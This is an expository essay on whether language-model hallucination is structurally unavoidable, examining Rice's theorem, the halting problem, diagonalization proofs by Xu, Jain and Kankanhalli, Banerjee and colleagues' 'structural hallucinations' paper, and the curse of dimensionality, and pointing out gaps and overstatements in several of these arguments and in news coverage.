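# Rice's theorem and the curse of dimensionality as arguments that language-model hallucination is structural

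## What hallucination, undecidability and high dimension mean

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a plausible but false output that a system presents as true. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, hallucinate often enough that developers have spent years trying to stop it. Several authors argue that developers can never fully succeed because hallucination is structural, meaning that it follows from what a language model is and no design, data or training could remove it. Some of these arguments start from the theory of computation, where proofs since the 1930s have shown that no program can answer certain questions. Others start from geometry and statistics, where the number of examples a learner needs can grow enormously with the number of quantities that vary. Both kinds of argument lead to the claim that language models "must" hallucinate, and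 much of the disagreement about them is about what "must" means.

In 2023, a federal judge fined a New York law firm $5,000 after a lawyer used ChatGPT to draft a brief in a personal injury suit. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*, the brief cited more than six past cases that did not exist. Such citations are false because the record of court decisions does not contain them. Theorists call a standard like this record the ground truth, meaning the function or set that determines which answers to a prompt are correct.

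ChatGPT could also have abstained, either by saying it didn't know of a suitable case or by declining to answer. An abstention may be useless to the lawyer, but it is not a hallucination in the ordinary sense. Some formal definitions are broader and count every mismatch between the model's output and the ground truth as a hallucination.

### Two descriptions of a language model

A language model is a program that takes a prompt and returns an answer. Once engineers have fixed the model's parameters, a maximum answer length and a rule for choosing words, the program stops on every prompt and returns some text. If *h*(*x*) is the model's answer to the prompt *x*, and *f*(*x*) is the correct answer, the model is wrong on *x* when *h*(*x*) differs from *f*(*x*). The arguments from computation theory mostly use this description.

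The statistical arguments treat the model as a probability distribution over strings, that is, over all possible pieces of text. At each step the model computes a probability for every candidate next word, given all the words so far. (Strictly the units are "tokens", which are words or fragments of words.) The probability of a whole text is then a product:

*p*(*w*₁, *w*₂, …, *w*ₙ) = *p*(*w*₁) × *p*(*w*₂ given *w*₁) × … × *p*(*w*ₙ given everything before it)

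To produce text, the software draws one word at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats. TechRadar's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots will never stop making stuff up* explains for lay readers that each word has a percentage chance of following the others in a given context, and that the percentage comes with no label for truth. This is roughly right, but the model computes the percentages anew for each context, including contexts absent from its training data, rather than looking them up in a table.

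The two descriptions can lead to different conclusions about whether a model hallucinates on a given prompt. Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to "Canberra" and 8% to "Sydney" after "The capital of Australia is". If the software always picks the most likely word, the answer is right every time. If it samples from these probabilities, about 8% of answers will be "Sydney", so hallucination on this prompt is a rate rather than a yes-or-no property.

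Neither description rules out abstention, since "I don't know" is a string like any other and training can make it more probable. Dilek Hakkani-Tür, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Scientific American that developers build language models to always produce an answer, even on topics absent from the training data. In principle, developers could build models that sometimes abstain instead.

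### Computable functions and the halting problem

Alan Turing gave the theory of computation a precise notion of a program in 1936. His imaginary machine has an unlimited tape of squares and a finite set of rules for moving along the tape and writing and erasing symbols. When the machine halts, whatever remains on the tape is its output. In Gizmodo's *Sorry, ChatGPT, Some Problems Will Always Be Too Hard for AI*, the computer scientist Jie Wang calls it the template for all of today's computers.

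A function is computable if some program halts with the right output on every input. Addition is computable, and so is any finite table, because a program can contain the table. A list of every case that American courts have decided is a finite table, so the invented precedents in the New York brief were failures on a question that is trivial by the standards of this theory.

A yes-or-no question about infinitely many cases is undecidable if no single program answers it correctly in all of them. The number of cases must be infinite. A question with only one case, for instance, is always decidable, because either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which. One example of an undecidable question is the domino problem, formulated by Hao Wang in 1961, which is the question of whether copies of a given set of tiles can cover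 an endless grid so that touching edges match. The answer is often easy to find for a particular set, but no algorithm works for every set.

The best-known undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. OpEdNews' *Sounding the Alarm on AI Alignment* contrasts a program that prints the digits of 10 divided by 2, which stops, with one that prints the digits of 10 divided by 3, which prints threes forever. Running a program can show that it stops, but not that it never will, because a program that is still running might stop later.

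The proof that no program decides halting is short. Suppose that somebody has written a perfect checker, *H*. Given the text of any program *P* and any input *x*, *H* always finishes and correctly prints either "halts" or "runs forever". Now use *H* as a part in a new program, *D*, which takes the text of a program *P* as its input and works as follows:

1. Run *H* on the program *P* with *P*'s own text as the input.
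2. If *H* prints "halts", go into an endless loop.
3. If *H* prints "runs forever", stop.

When *D* runs on its own text, it loops forever if *H* prints "halts" for this case, and stops if *H* prints "runs forever". *H* is wrong either way, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

For each proposed checker, the argument gives a program *D* on which that checker fails. A programmer can patch the checker to handle that program, but the patched version will fail on a different *D*. The argument doesn't show how often a checker fails, and a checker might conceivably be right about every program that anyone has ever had a reason to write.

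The proof also requires *H* to give a definite answer for every program. If *H* can answer "don't know", the contradiction disappears. For example, a checker can run the given program for a billion steps, print "halts" if the program has stopped by then, and print "don't know" otherwise. This checker is easy to write and never makes a false statement. Undecidability rules out only a checker that always gives a definite answer and is always right.

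In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that extends undecidability from halting to practically every question about what programs do. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow emphasizes the words "in general" when he discusses the theorem in *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025). He writes that no method reveals what an arbitrary program does, yet people did know how most well-designed programs worked, or were supposed to work. He thinks neural networks are different because people can mostly study them only by looking at inputs and outputs.

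### Dimension

The other family of arguments relies on counting rather than paradoxes. The dimension of a data set is the number of coordinates that describe each item in it. A house described by its floor area and age is a point in two dimensions. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in 784 dimensions, one for the brightness of each pixel. Language models also turn each word into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, so a passage of text becomes a point in a space with very many dimensions.

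If ten evenly spaced points cover a line, covering a square equally finely takes 100 points, and a cube takes 1,000. In *d* dimensions the number is 10 to the power *d*. A trillion training examples could fill the grid in twelve dimensions. In twenty dimensions, still far fewer than 784, they would cover at most one grid point in a hundred million.

Counting strings gives a similar result. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 sequences of ten tokens, far more than any collection of text could contain. The exact wording of nearly every long prompt is therefore absent from the training data.

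Researchers call this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality. It hurts a learner when the correct answer can change freely from one grid point to the next, because an example at one point then gives no information about its neighbours, and the learner can only guess in the empty regions. But often the answer can't change that freely, and real data usually don't spread over the whole space. For example, photographs of a clock with a single hand may each contain a million pixels, but only the hand's position varies, so sixty photographs can cover every position to the nearest minute. The number of independent directions in which data really vary is their intrinsic dimension, and the arguments from high dimension depend largely on how small that number is for language.

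### Three meanings of "unavoidable"

Authors who call hallucination unavoidable may be making any of three claims:

- Every model gives a wrong answer to at least one prompt.
- Every model gives wrong answers to infinitely many prompts.
- Every model's error rate on the prompts people send is above some fixed positive number, such as 1%.

The error rate is the probability of a wrong answer when prompts come from a stated distribution, such as a chatbot's actual traffic. We can call the fixed number in the last claim an error floor.

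Whether one wrong answer matters depends on the standard. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, so one error on any subject, however obscure, makes a system unsafe. A lawyer writing a brief needs to know how often the system's answers will be wrong, and for that he needs to know about an error floor.

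Even if every model is wrong on infinitely many prompts, their error rates may have no positive lower bound. Suppose the prompts are numbered, and half of all requests are for prompt 1, a quarter for prompt 2, an eighth for prompt 3, and so on. Suppose also that a model can memorize the answers to any finite number of prompts and gets all the others wrong. Every such model is wrong on infinitely many prompts, but one that has memorized the first forty answers has an error rate of 1 in 2 to the power 40, which is less than one in a trillion. Memorizing each subsequent answer halves the rate, so a model that memorizes enough of them can get below any positive error rate.

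The implication also fails in the other direction. If one request in twenty asks for today's date and a model always gets it wrong, that prompt alone makes the error rate at least 5%. The error rate depends on how much of the traffic gets wrong answers. In real traffic, prompt frequency surely falls off much more slowly than in the toy example, and many rare questions can together make up a large share of requests.

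Published hallucination rates measure how often particular models hallucinate on particular tests. In April 2024, for example, Scientific American put the lowest rates on a leaderboard run by the company Vectara at around 3 to 5%. Such a measurement alone cannot show whether much lower rates are possible.

### How the claim reached the public

In January 2024, Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli of the National University of Singapore released the proof that brought the idea to general readers. It uses a relative of the halting argument to show that no language model can learn every computable function. In a joint e-mail to Scientific American, they wrote that for any such model "there is a part of the real world that it cannot learn". This leaves open how big that part is and whether anyone ever asks about it. According to the magazine's headline, chatbots "will never stop" hallucinating,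 but according to the line below it, there are ways to minimize the problem. These claims are compatible only if the headline means that some errors will always remain.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told the magazine that the proof appeared to be accurate but was too broad to explain specific confabulations. He also pointed out that chatbots hallucinate on simple requests, which the proof does not require them to do. His response seems right, and it means that everyday hallucination needs another explanation.

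A 2025 paper from OpenAI prompted more claims that hallucination is inevitable. Xing, in *Why OpenAI’s solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT*, told readers that hallucinations are "mathematically inevitable", and McKissock (2025), in *Hallucinations Are Inherent to AI*, repeated this to users of a university library. OpenAI's argument is statistical and has little in common with the Singapore proof, though someone reading the headlines could easily think that one confirms the other.

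By the autumn of 2026, news outlets were applying the theorems to AI in general. In September, InternetUA's *Межа суперінтелекту* ("The limit of superintelligence", 2026) presented the halting problem and Rice's theorem as proof that no AI could fully verify another. Around the start of October, RBC-Ukraine and a Russian-language item, *Невозможность создания абсолютно безопасного ИИ доказана математически* ("The impossibility of creating absolutely safe AI is mathematically proved"), presented Rice's theorem and combinatorial explosion as two barriers to safe AI. Both credit a study in the *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society* but give no author or title. Rice's 1953 paper appeared in that journal, so the "study" is most likely that paper, which concerns programs in general. The material on quantum computing must come from another source, because the algorithm it refers to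 dates from 1996.

Their example of combinatorial explosion is a courier who needs the shortest round trip. With 20 cities, RBC-Ukraine reports, there are 2.4 quintillion combinations and the calculation takes 77 years. That is how long a computer would need to try every order of the cities at a billion per second. But the shortest route can also be found by methods that rule out huge numbers of routes without trying them. The University of Waterloo's *UK49687* describes a project in which mathematicians used such methods to find the shortest possible walk to 24,727 British pubs with ten months of computing.

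The same article describes six safety parameters with ten settings each, which make a million combinations. This is the ten-points-per-axis example with *d* equal to 6. A computer can easily handle a million cases, and the difficulty comes only as the number of parameters grows. The article also grants that delivery firms take seconds to find routes within a few per cent of the ideal, and that better AI models make more accurate guesses. Both concessions concern the size or frequency of errors, which neither Rice's theorem nor the number of possible routes limits.

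## Rice's theorem and the claim that hallucination is structural

Rice first proved his theorem in 1951, in a doctoral dissertation at Syracuse University. It concerns semantic properties of programs, which depend only on what a program does: what it prints for each input, and on which inputs it runs forever. "Prints 4 when the input is 2 + 2" is a semantic property. "Has fewer than a thousand lines" isn't, because two programs of different lengths can give the same output for every input. A property is trivial if all programs have it or none do. In modern terms, the theorem is:

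*Every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable.*

In other words, no program can read the text of an arbitrary program and always report correctly whether that program has the property.

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, stated the result for sets of whole numbers that a program can list. If some of these sets have a property and others lack it, no "effective general method" can determine from a program whether the set it lists has the property. He added that there would be "special methods for particular functions".

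### The proof

The proof is a reduction. It shows that anyone who could test for the property could also solve the halting problem, which Turing had shown to be unsolvable.

Suppose that somebody has a perfect tester for some non-trivial semantic property. Take a program that runs forever on every input, and call it *Loop*. We can assume that *Loop* lacks the property. (If it has the property, we can work with the opposite property instead and swap the tester's answers.) Since the property is non-trivial, some other program, *B*, has it. Now, to find out whether a program *M* halts on an input *w*, write a new program *T* that does the following with its own input *x*:

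1. Run *M* on *w* and ignore the result.
2. Run *B* on *x* and print whatever *B* prints.

If *M* halts on *w*, then *T* always reaches the second step and behaves exactly like *B*, so it has the property. If *M* runs forever on *w*, then *T* never finishes the first step and behaves exactly like *Loop*, so it lacks the property. The tester's answer for *T* therefore shows whether *M* halts on *w*. The tester only reads *T*'s text, so *T* never has to be run. Such a tester would solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

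The proof works only for semantic properties, because the tester must return the same answer for *T* and *B* whenever they behave alike, even though their texts differ.

### A test for "never hallucinates"

A program never hallucinates if it gives no false answer to any prompt. Once the ground truth is fixed, this depends only on the program's answers, so it is a semantic property. It is also non-trivial, because a program that always prints "I don't know" has it and one that always prints "The capital of Australia is Sydney" does not. Rice's theorem therefore implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever hallucinates.

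The reduction takes *M* and *w* and builds an answering program that responds to any prompt by first running *M* on *w* and then stating that the capital of Australia is Sydney. This program hallucinates if and only if *M* halts on *w*. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applies the same construction to harm. Its program runs a Turing machine on some input and then executes a routine that harms humans, so it does harm exactly when the machine halts.

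One might object that the answering program could run forever without replying, whereas a chatbot always stops. But the result also holds for programs that always reply. On a prompt of *n* characters, let the program run *M* on *w* for only *n* steps. If *M* has halted by then, the program claims that the capital is Sydney, and otherwise it prints "I don't know". If *M* never halts, every reply is an honest abstention. If *M* halts after 5,000 steps, every prompt of 5,000 characters or more gets a false answer. Rice proved a general result of this kind, which covers programs that give an output for every input. (Both versions need prompts of unlimited length, which real models don't accept.)

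Matthew Fox, a physicist at the University of Colorado, points out in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) that Rice's theorem covers only the relation between a program's inputs and outputs. He thinks intelligence also depends on speed, since a ChatGPT that took a year over each reply would hardly seem intelligent. He therefore rejects the claim by Alfonseca and colleagues that the theorem makes intelligence undecidable. His objection doesn't apply to hallucination, because a false answer is false however long it takes. Also requiring fast answers wouldn't make the property decidable, since the step-counting program above replies quickly. The objection would apply to definitions that count any conflict with the training data as a hallucination. Two models trained on different data could give identical answers, so hallucination in that sense is not a semantic property.

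### From "no general test" to "every model errs"

Rice's theorem limits what anyone can find out about hallucination, but it doesn't imply that every language model hallucinates. As Fox stresses, the theorem rules out a method that works for every program, not a correct verdict on a particular one.

Some programs provably never hallucinate. One is the program that always abstains. A more useful example contains a checked table of fifty capitals, answers questions about those countries in a fixed form, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Adding a provably correct routine for sums such as 417 + 385 would let it answer infinitely many questions without error. It would be a poor commercial chatbot, but it maps prompts to answers, so an argument that applies to every such program must apply to it.

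Rice's theorem applies to "never hallucinates" only because some programs never hallucinate. If every program hallucinated, the property would be trivial, and a tester that always printed "hallucinates" would always be right. Using the theorem to prove the property undecidable therefore assumes that some programs have it, so the theorem cannot be the reason that all programs hallucinate.

A stricter standard would require a program to answer every question correctly, with no abstentions. If the questions include all those about halting, no program meets this standard, because the halting problem is undecidable. The property of meeting it is therefore trivial, and Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it.

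Engineers also don't have to judge arbitrary programs. They can write a program together with a proof that it works, and reject any program that lacks one. Alfonseca and colleagues note that this kind of formal verification succeeds for restricted classes of programs, for example in train scheduling, though they consider it unusable for a superintelligence that takes the state of the world as its input. It may well be hopeless for a large language model too, but for reasons that don't follow from Rice's theorem. A model has billions of parameters, and nobody can write down a complete specification of "true answer" for ordinary questions.

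### Questions on which every yes-or-no answerer fails

Undecidability can force errors if a program must always answer yes or no. Suppose that a model answers every question of the form "Does program *P* halt on input *x*?" this way. By Turing's proof, it is wrong at least once. In fact, it is wrong infinitely often. If it were wrong on only, say, forty questions, a second program could look up those forty in a table of correct answers and use the model for the rest. The second program would be right about every question, which is impossible. Nobody needs to know which forty questions belong in the table, because the contradiction requires only that such a program exists.

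*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) gives this patching proof in its account of why language models hallucinate, and concludes that undecidable problems force hallucination. The models in its theorem can output only 0 or 1, so they cannot abstain. The surrounding text does discuss a model that refuses to answer, and calls the result incompleteness, but an incomplete model has not asserted anything false. The theorem establishes that a model must either make false statements about some programs or leave some questions open.

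A program that never makes a false statement about halting must leave infinitely many halting questions unanswered. If it left only finitely many, a table could supply the missing answers, and the program and table together would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) counts the lack of a definite answer as one of the ways to fail, so it covers missing answers as well as false ones. It also notes that an algorithm may still answer the halting question for some inputs.

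The infinitely many errors can all be far from anything a user would ask. For example, the checker that runs a program for a billion steps could print "runs forever" instead of "don't know". It would then be wrong only about programs that stop after more than a billion steps. Such programs can be very small. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a Turing machine with only six states, apart from the halting state, that stops after more than 10^36,534 steps. But people found that machine by searching for record-breaking machines, and few users will happen to give one to a chatbot.

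Mohsin and colleagues think undecidability matters in everyday use. They give three examples of questions that they say users naturally pose: "Will this loop terminate?", whether a set of axioms leads to a contradiction, and "Generate a sentence you cannot generate". The last is an instruction that can't be followed rather than an undecidable question, and a model can reply that it's impossible. The other two belong to undecidable families of questions. But a user asks about one loop, often one as simple as counting to ten, and no theorem rules out a correct answer about that loop.

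Tests on realistic programs suggest that current models handle most such cases. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) gave five language models 2,328 C programs from a 2025 competition for verification software. The median program was about 6,000 tokens long. The models had to judge whether each program stops on all possible inputs, and could answer "unknown". They were graded by F1 score, which combines the share of a model's verdicts that are right with the share of cases that it finds, and 1 is perfect. GPT-5 scored 0.98 for programs that always stop and 0.97 for programs that can run forever. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.98 and 0.96. GPT-4o, included as a model without step-by-step reasoning, scored 0.73 and 0.49.

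The models were much worse at justifying their verdicts. For each program that can run forever, they had to describe an infinite run in a form that other software could check. Only 41.4% of GPT-5's correct verdicts on these programs came with a valid description. Sultan and colleagues also used the competition's scoring, which gives no points for "unknown" but deducts 32 for wrongly declaring that a program always stops. They sampled ten answers per program and recorded "unknown" whenever the answers disagreed. This raised the score of Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, from 225 to 2,895. GPT-5 scored 3,520 with the same method, behind only the winning verification tool.

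*CWM* (2025), which introduces a language model for code, describes a similar test on programs translated from C into Python. The model's designers expected it to be hard to judge whether a program terminates, because the problem is undecidable. With step-by-step reasoning, both their model and Qwen3 judged about 94% of cases correctly on the first attempt.

Both tests are limited to programs with a known answer, since otherwise nobody could score them. They therefore don't show how models behave on hard cases where the answer is unknown. But undecidability is a poor explanation of the errors the models did make, because a person or another program had already settled every one of those questions. Sultan and colleagues found that performance fell as programs got longer, which looks like an ordinary limit on ability.

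Nobody seems to know what share of chatbot traffic consists of questions from undecidable families. The New York lawyer's request for precedents certainly did not belong to such a family. I suspect the share is very small, though programmers who ask about their code will raise it somewhat.

### "Structural hallucinations"

The term "structural hallucination" comes from Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla's *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This* (2024). They claim that a language model has a non-zero probability of hallucinating at every stage of its operation, and that no change in design, data or fact-checking can remove that probability. Mohsin and colleagues cite the paper to support the claim that hallucination is inevitable. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) cites Banerjee and colleagues' advice to "live with" hallucinations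 as an example of what people conclude from impossibility theorems, and asks whether inevitability has any practical implications.

Banerjee and colleagues distinguish five stages: training, retrieving a fact, working out what the user means, generating the text, and checking it afterwards. Their proofs, none of which calculates a probability, draw on Gödel's work, the halting problem and the acceptance problem (determining whether a given Turing machine ends in an "accept" state on a given input).

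For the training data, they use a sentence modelled on Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms that a program can list, and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, leaves some true statement of arithmetic unprovable. Their sentence asserts that some true facts are missing from the model's own training data. If a model prints the sentence and it is false, the model has stated a falsehood. If it is true, they argue, nothing in the training data can verify it, and they count an unverifiable output as a hallucination too.

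The argument assumes that a model has printed the sentence, but nothing forces a model to do so. In the second case the output is true, so it is a hallucination only under a changed definition. It may also be verifiable, because a database that contains "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Australia is in the Southern Hemisphere" supports the fact that Canberra is in the Southern Hemisphere, even if it doesn't contain that fact. No finite database holds every truth, but showing this doesn't require Gödel's theorem, since arithmetic alone has infinitely many truths. Nor does this limit force a model to say anything false, because a model can work out a sum that it has never stored, and abstain when it can't work out the answer.

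For retrieval, the paper represents the search for a fact as a Turing machine that should accept only one string, the correct fact. It claims that no program can decide, for every machine and string, whether the machine accepts only that string, but its proof has a gap. To find out whether *M* accepts *x*, the proof uses the supposed decider to check whether *M* accepts only *x*. If *M* accepts both *x* and another string, the decider correctly answers no, and the method wrongly concludes that *M* doesn't accept *x*. Building a machine that rejects everything except *x* and treats *x* as *M* would closes the gap, because this machine accepts only *x* exactly when *M* accepts *x*. The paper uses the same construction in its closing remarks on the emptiness problem (whether a machine accepts any input at all) for machines more powerful than Turing machines.

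So retrieval in this sense is undecidable, but the result is again about judging arbitrary programs. A program that searches a finite list of court decisions and prints the one with the requested name, or "not found" if there is none, retrieves correctly every time. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that a language model "can never predict if it will choose the needle", meaning the item it was asked to find. Even if that were true, the model might still retrieve the right item every time.

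The proof about the user's intent uses the same formal problem, except that the strings now stand for possible meanings of a phrase. It uses nothing specific to language. The informal explanation is more convincing. Prompts are often ambiguous, as when someone asks about "the meaning of lead" and the model has to choose between the metal and leadership. But this is an observation about prompts rather than a theorem, and a model could ask which meaning the user intended.

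In their argument about generation, the authors recognize that a problem can be undecidable for programs in general but decidable for a smaller class, such as language models. They therefore rely on an earlier result that a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, can simulate any Turing machine. If so, no program can decide for every such model and prompt whether the output will ever end. From this they infer that a model cannot know what it will generate, that it "can generate anything at all", and therefore that it can generate hallucinations.

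This inference fails, because an output of unpredictable length need not have unpredictable content. If a program runs *M* on *w* and prints the letter "a" after every step, no general method can determine whether its output ends, but we know that it will never contain a "b". The paper also proves, by an argument much like Turing's, that no program can predict the output of every model on every input. That is correct, but a system can check an answer without predicting it, by writing a draft and checking the draft before the user sees anything.

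A simpler argument does show that a language model can have a non-zero probability of producing a falsehood. Language models normally compute word probabilities with a formula called softmax, which makes every probability positive. If the software draws from the full distribution, it can produce any finite text, including any false one. But this depends on how the software picks words. If it always takes the most likely word, it can produce only one text for a given prompt, and every other text has a probability of zero. Sultan and colleagues set a common cut-off called top-p to 0.95, which keeps only the most likely words that together make up 95% of the probability. Even where the probability of a falsehood is positive, it could be one in a trillion.

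In their argument about fact-checking, Banerjee and colleagues compare a model with an ideal model that gives the perfect response to every prompt. They count any difference between the two outputs as a hallucination, even a missing full stop. They claim that no fact-checker can turn the first model's output into the ideal one for every prompt in a finite number of corrections. But their fact-checker receives the ideal model as an input, so it can run that model on the prompt and print the result, which takes one correction. In practice, nobody has an ideal model to copy, but the proof assumes one. They wrongly infer that if the corrected output matches the ideal one, the original model must have produced an output. A fact-checker that copies the ideal model produces a match whether or not the original model produced anything.

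The paper also illustrates all five claims with one prompt, which was given to chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The prompt asks for a five-word sentence preceded by "Exactly five more words left", with further countdown phrases before that for as long as they can be added. The expected response has no beginning, because another phrase can always go in front. As printed, the prompt also asks for the word "five" where the expected response has "ten". All three chatbots departed from the expected response, but no person could have produced it either, so the test is weak evidence about how models handle requests that somebody could fulfil.

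In *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, Karpowicz (2025) reaches his own impossibility result by another route, but he reads these arguments as mostly about the difficulty of detecting hallucinations with limited access to the ground truth, more than about any limit on inference, the process by which a model arrives at its answer. This fits the fact-checking argument well, since that argument depends on whether the checker has the right answers. The proofs about retrieval and generation also concern what an observer could determine in advance about a program, although judging a whole program is a different task from spotting a single false output. A program can give correct answers even if no general method could have certified that it would.

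## The proof by diagonalization and the reply that its errors can be rare

The proof in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, January 2024) concerns the answers that models give, not whether anyone could certify them in advance. It uses diagonalization, which means building a function that differs from every function on a list: from the first at the first input, from the second at the second input, and so on.

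### The formal world

Nobody can write down the correct answer to every real question, so Xu and colleagues use a "formal world". It consists of a computable function *f* that gives exactly one correct output *f*(*s*) for every string *s*. If the correct output for "Is shark a fish or mammal?" is "Fish.", then any other output is an error, even "It's a fish" or "I don't know".

In this setting, a model is any program that always stops with some output. Training gives it prompts paired with correct outputs, one pair at a time. The model starts in an untrained state *h*₀, and after *i* pairs it is in state *hᵢ*. The proof sets no limit on the number of pairs or the training time, and it assumes nothing about the model's architecture.

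A model hallucinates with respect to *f* if every one of its states gives a wrong output for at least one string. In symbols, for every *i* there is an *s* such that *h*ᵢ(*s*) ≠ *f*(*s*).

Under this definition, a model may make a million errors during training and still not count as hallucinating, provided that it eventually reaches a state with no errors. The paper gives the example of functions that output 0 for all but finitely many strings. A model can learn any of these by storing the pairs it has seen and outputting 0 for everything else. Once it has seen the last exception, it is right everywhere. But the definition is also very strict, because a model hallucinates if each of its states is wrong about even one string, including a string that nobody would ever type.

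### The three theorems

*Theorem 1. For any list of models that a program can produce, there is a computable ground truth f on which all of them hallucinate.*

The list may be infinite. Today's models all answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the prompt's length. A program can list all functions computable in polynomial time, so a single list covers every current model.

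Each model has infinitely many states, and the proof first puts the states of all the models on a single list. The list starts with model 1 untrained, model 2 untrained, model 1 after one pair, and model 3 untrained, and continues so that every state eventually gets a place. The proof also lists the prompts, for instance by length and then alphabetically. It then defines *f* to give the *k*-th prompt a different output from the one the *k*-th state gives, so every state is wrong on at least one prompt.

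The states depend on training pairs that come from *f*, and *f* depends on the states. This is not circular if the pairs arrive in the order of the prompt list, because the state in place *k* has then been trained on at most the first *k* − 1 pairs, and those values of *f* are already fixed when the *k*-th is chosen.

The table shows the construction for three states, which it calls models for short. The answers are whole numbers.

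| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **7** | 5 | 3 |
| Model 2 | 7 | **4** | 10 |
| Model 3 | 1 | 4 | **9** |
| *f* for Theorem 1 | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| *f* for Theorem 2 | 8 | 6 | 11 |

For Theorem 1, *f* adds one to each number on the diagonal (in bold). All three models are wrong about at least one prompt, but Model 1 is right about prompt 2 and Model 2 is right about prompt 3. If the table went on forever, a model could be right about every prompt except its own diagonal one.

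*Theorem 2. For any such list, there is a computable ground truth on which every state of every model is wrong about infinitely many prompts.*

Here *f* gives the *k*-th prompt an output that differs from the outputs of all the first *k* states. In the table, this output is one more than the largest of theirs. For prompt 3, the first three states output 3, 10 and 9, so the correct output is 11. The state in place *k* is now wrong about prompt *k* and every prompt after it.

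*Theorem 3. For every computable model, there is a computable ground truth on which each of its states is wrong about infinitely many prompts.*

This follows from applying Theorem 2 to a list of one model. It covers models of any kind, including ones that need far more than polynomial time, but each model may need its own *f*. No single computable *f* can cause errors in every program that always stops, because one of those programs computes *f* correctly.

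Xu and colleagues also conclude that no model can eliminate its own hallucinations by reasoning in steps or checking its work. A model that does these things is still computable, so Theorem 3 applies to it.

### A ground truth made from the models' answers

The function for Theorem 1 in the table is easy to compute. A fourth program can run Model *k* on prompt *k*, add one, and get every answer right. This program always stops, so it counts as a language model by the paper's definition. If we add it to the list, the construction gives a new *f* on which this program fails, but another program computes the new *f* correctly.

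The theorems therefore show that for every model there is some possible world in which it fails. It doesn't follow that every model fails in our world. For example, a program that adds whole numbers correctly gives 802 for 417 + 385, which is right in our world. By Theorem 3 there is also a ground truth on which the program is wrong infinitely often, and in that world the correct answer might be 803.

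Later papers sometimes confuse these claims. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) correctly reports that no finite model can approximate all computable functions, but adds that there will always be inputs on which a model "diverges from the target". The theorems allow a model to match a particular target, meaning the function it is meant to learn, perfectly. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports the mathematics more accurately, as a proof that no computable model can learn all ground-truth functions. It still cites the proof among arguments that hallucination is a "structural inevitability" of generating text word by word.

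Xu and colleagues also prove, in an appendix, that for any list of computable functions that a program can produce, some model can learn every function on the list without error, each from a finite number of training pairs. The idea goes back to Mark Gold's work in 1967. The model always answers with the first function on the list that agrees with all the pairs so far. Every wrong function eventually disagrees with some pair, and only finitely many functions come before the correct one, so the model eventually reaches the correct function and keeps using it.

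Since a program can list all polynomial-time functions, a single training procedure could eventually become perfect in every world whose ground truth is one of those functions. The procedure would be hopelessly slow, and nobody could tell from the training pairs alone when it had become perfect. It also wouldn't help with questions whose answers no program can compute, such as the halting problem, which the paper mentions as a real example. Still, its existence means that diagonalization does not rule out a perfect model of a particular computable world.

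### Models that may decline to answer

Because each prompt has only one correct output, "I don't know" is an error unless *f* gives exactly those words. Xu and colleagues write in a side note that a model may refuse any number of questions, but once it answers one outside its training data, the diagonal construction can make that answer wrong, so the model "will hallucinate in some formal world".

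As with addition, that world doesn't have to be ours. A program that adds numbers and otherwise abstains makes false claims only in worlds where arithmetic is different.

*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) treats the case where a system must answer every input as already standard. It asks instead about coverage, or how large a class of inputs a system that never hallucinates can be guaranteed to answer correctly. This seems the better question, since a useful system has to answer something.

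In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Bowen Xu (2025), who is not an author of the Singapore proof, accepts that the theorems are valid within their framework but finds the framework too restrictive. He points out that many different sentences can express the same correct answer and that "I don't know" should not simply count as wrong. He also objects that infinitely many errors require infinitely many prompts, whereas real models accept only prompts of limited length, so a training set could in theory contain every prompt, given enough data and resources.

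### From the formal world to the real one

Xu and colleagues claim that their result holds for real chatbots because "the formal world is a part of the real world" and real models are among the computable ones. But there are as many formal worlds as there are computable functions, and the proof picks one that the model gets wrong. People could ask a real chatbot about that function, but they would have to describe it, and the description would make a new prompt. The theorem shows that the model is wrong about the original prompt *if* the correct answer is *f*(*s*), but it doesn't show that the model is wrong about the longer prompt that explains what *f* is.

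The paper also argues that its models are "far more powerful" than real ones because they have unlimited training data and time, so whatever they can't do, real models can't do either. This comparison is fair for models that face the same ground truth, but it doesn't show that an error in a constructed world would also occur in ours.

A different construction does force errors in our world, for a model that gives a fixed answer to each prompt and never abstains. Write a program *P* that does the following:

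1. Compose the prompt "What does this program print?", followed by *P*'s own text. (There is a standard trick for making a program reproduce its own text.)
2. Run the model on this prompt.
3. Print 1 if the model answered 0, and print 0 if it answered anything else.

Whatever the model answers, *P* prints something different. Anyone can find the correct answer by running *P*. Adding comments to *P* gives infinitely many prompts of this kind, so the model is wrong on infinitely many questions that have correct answers.

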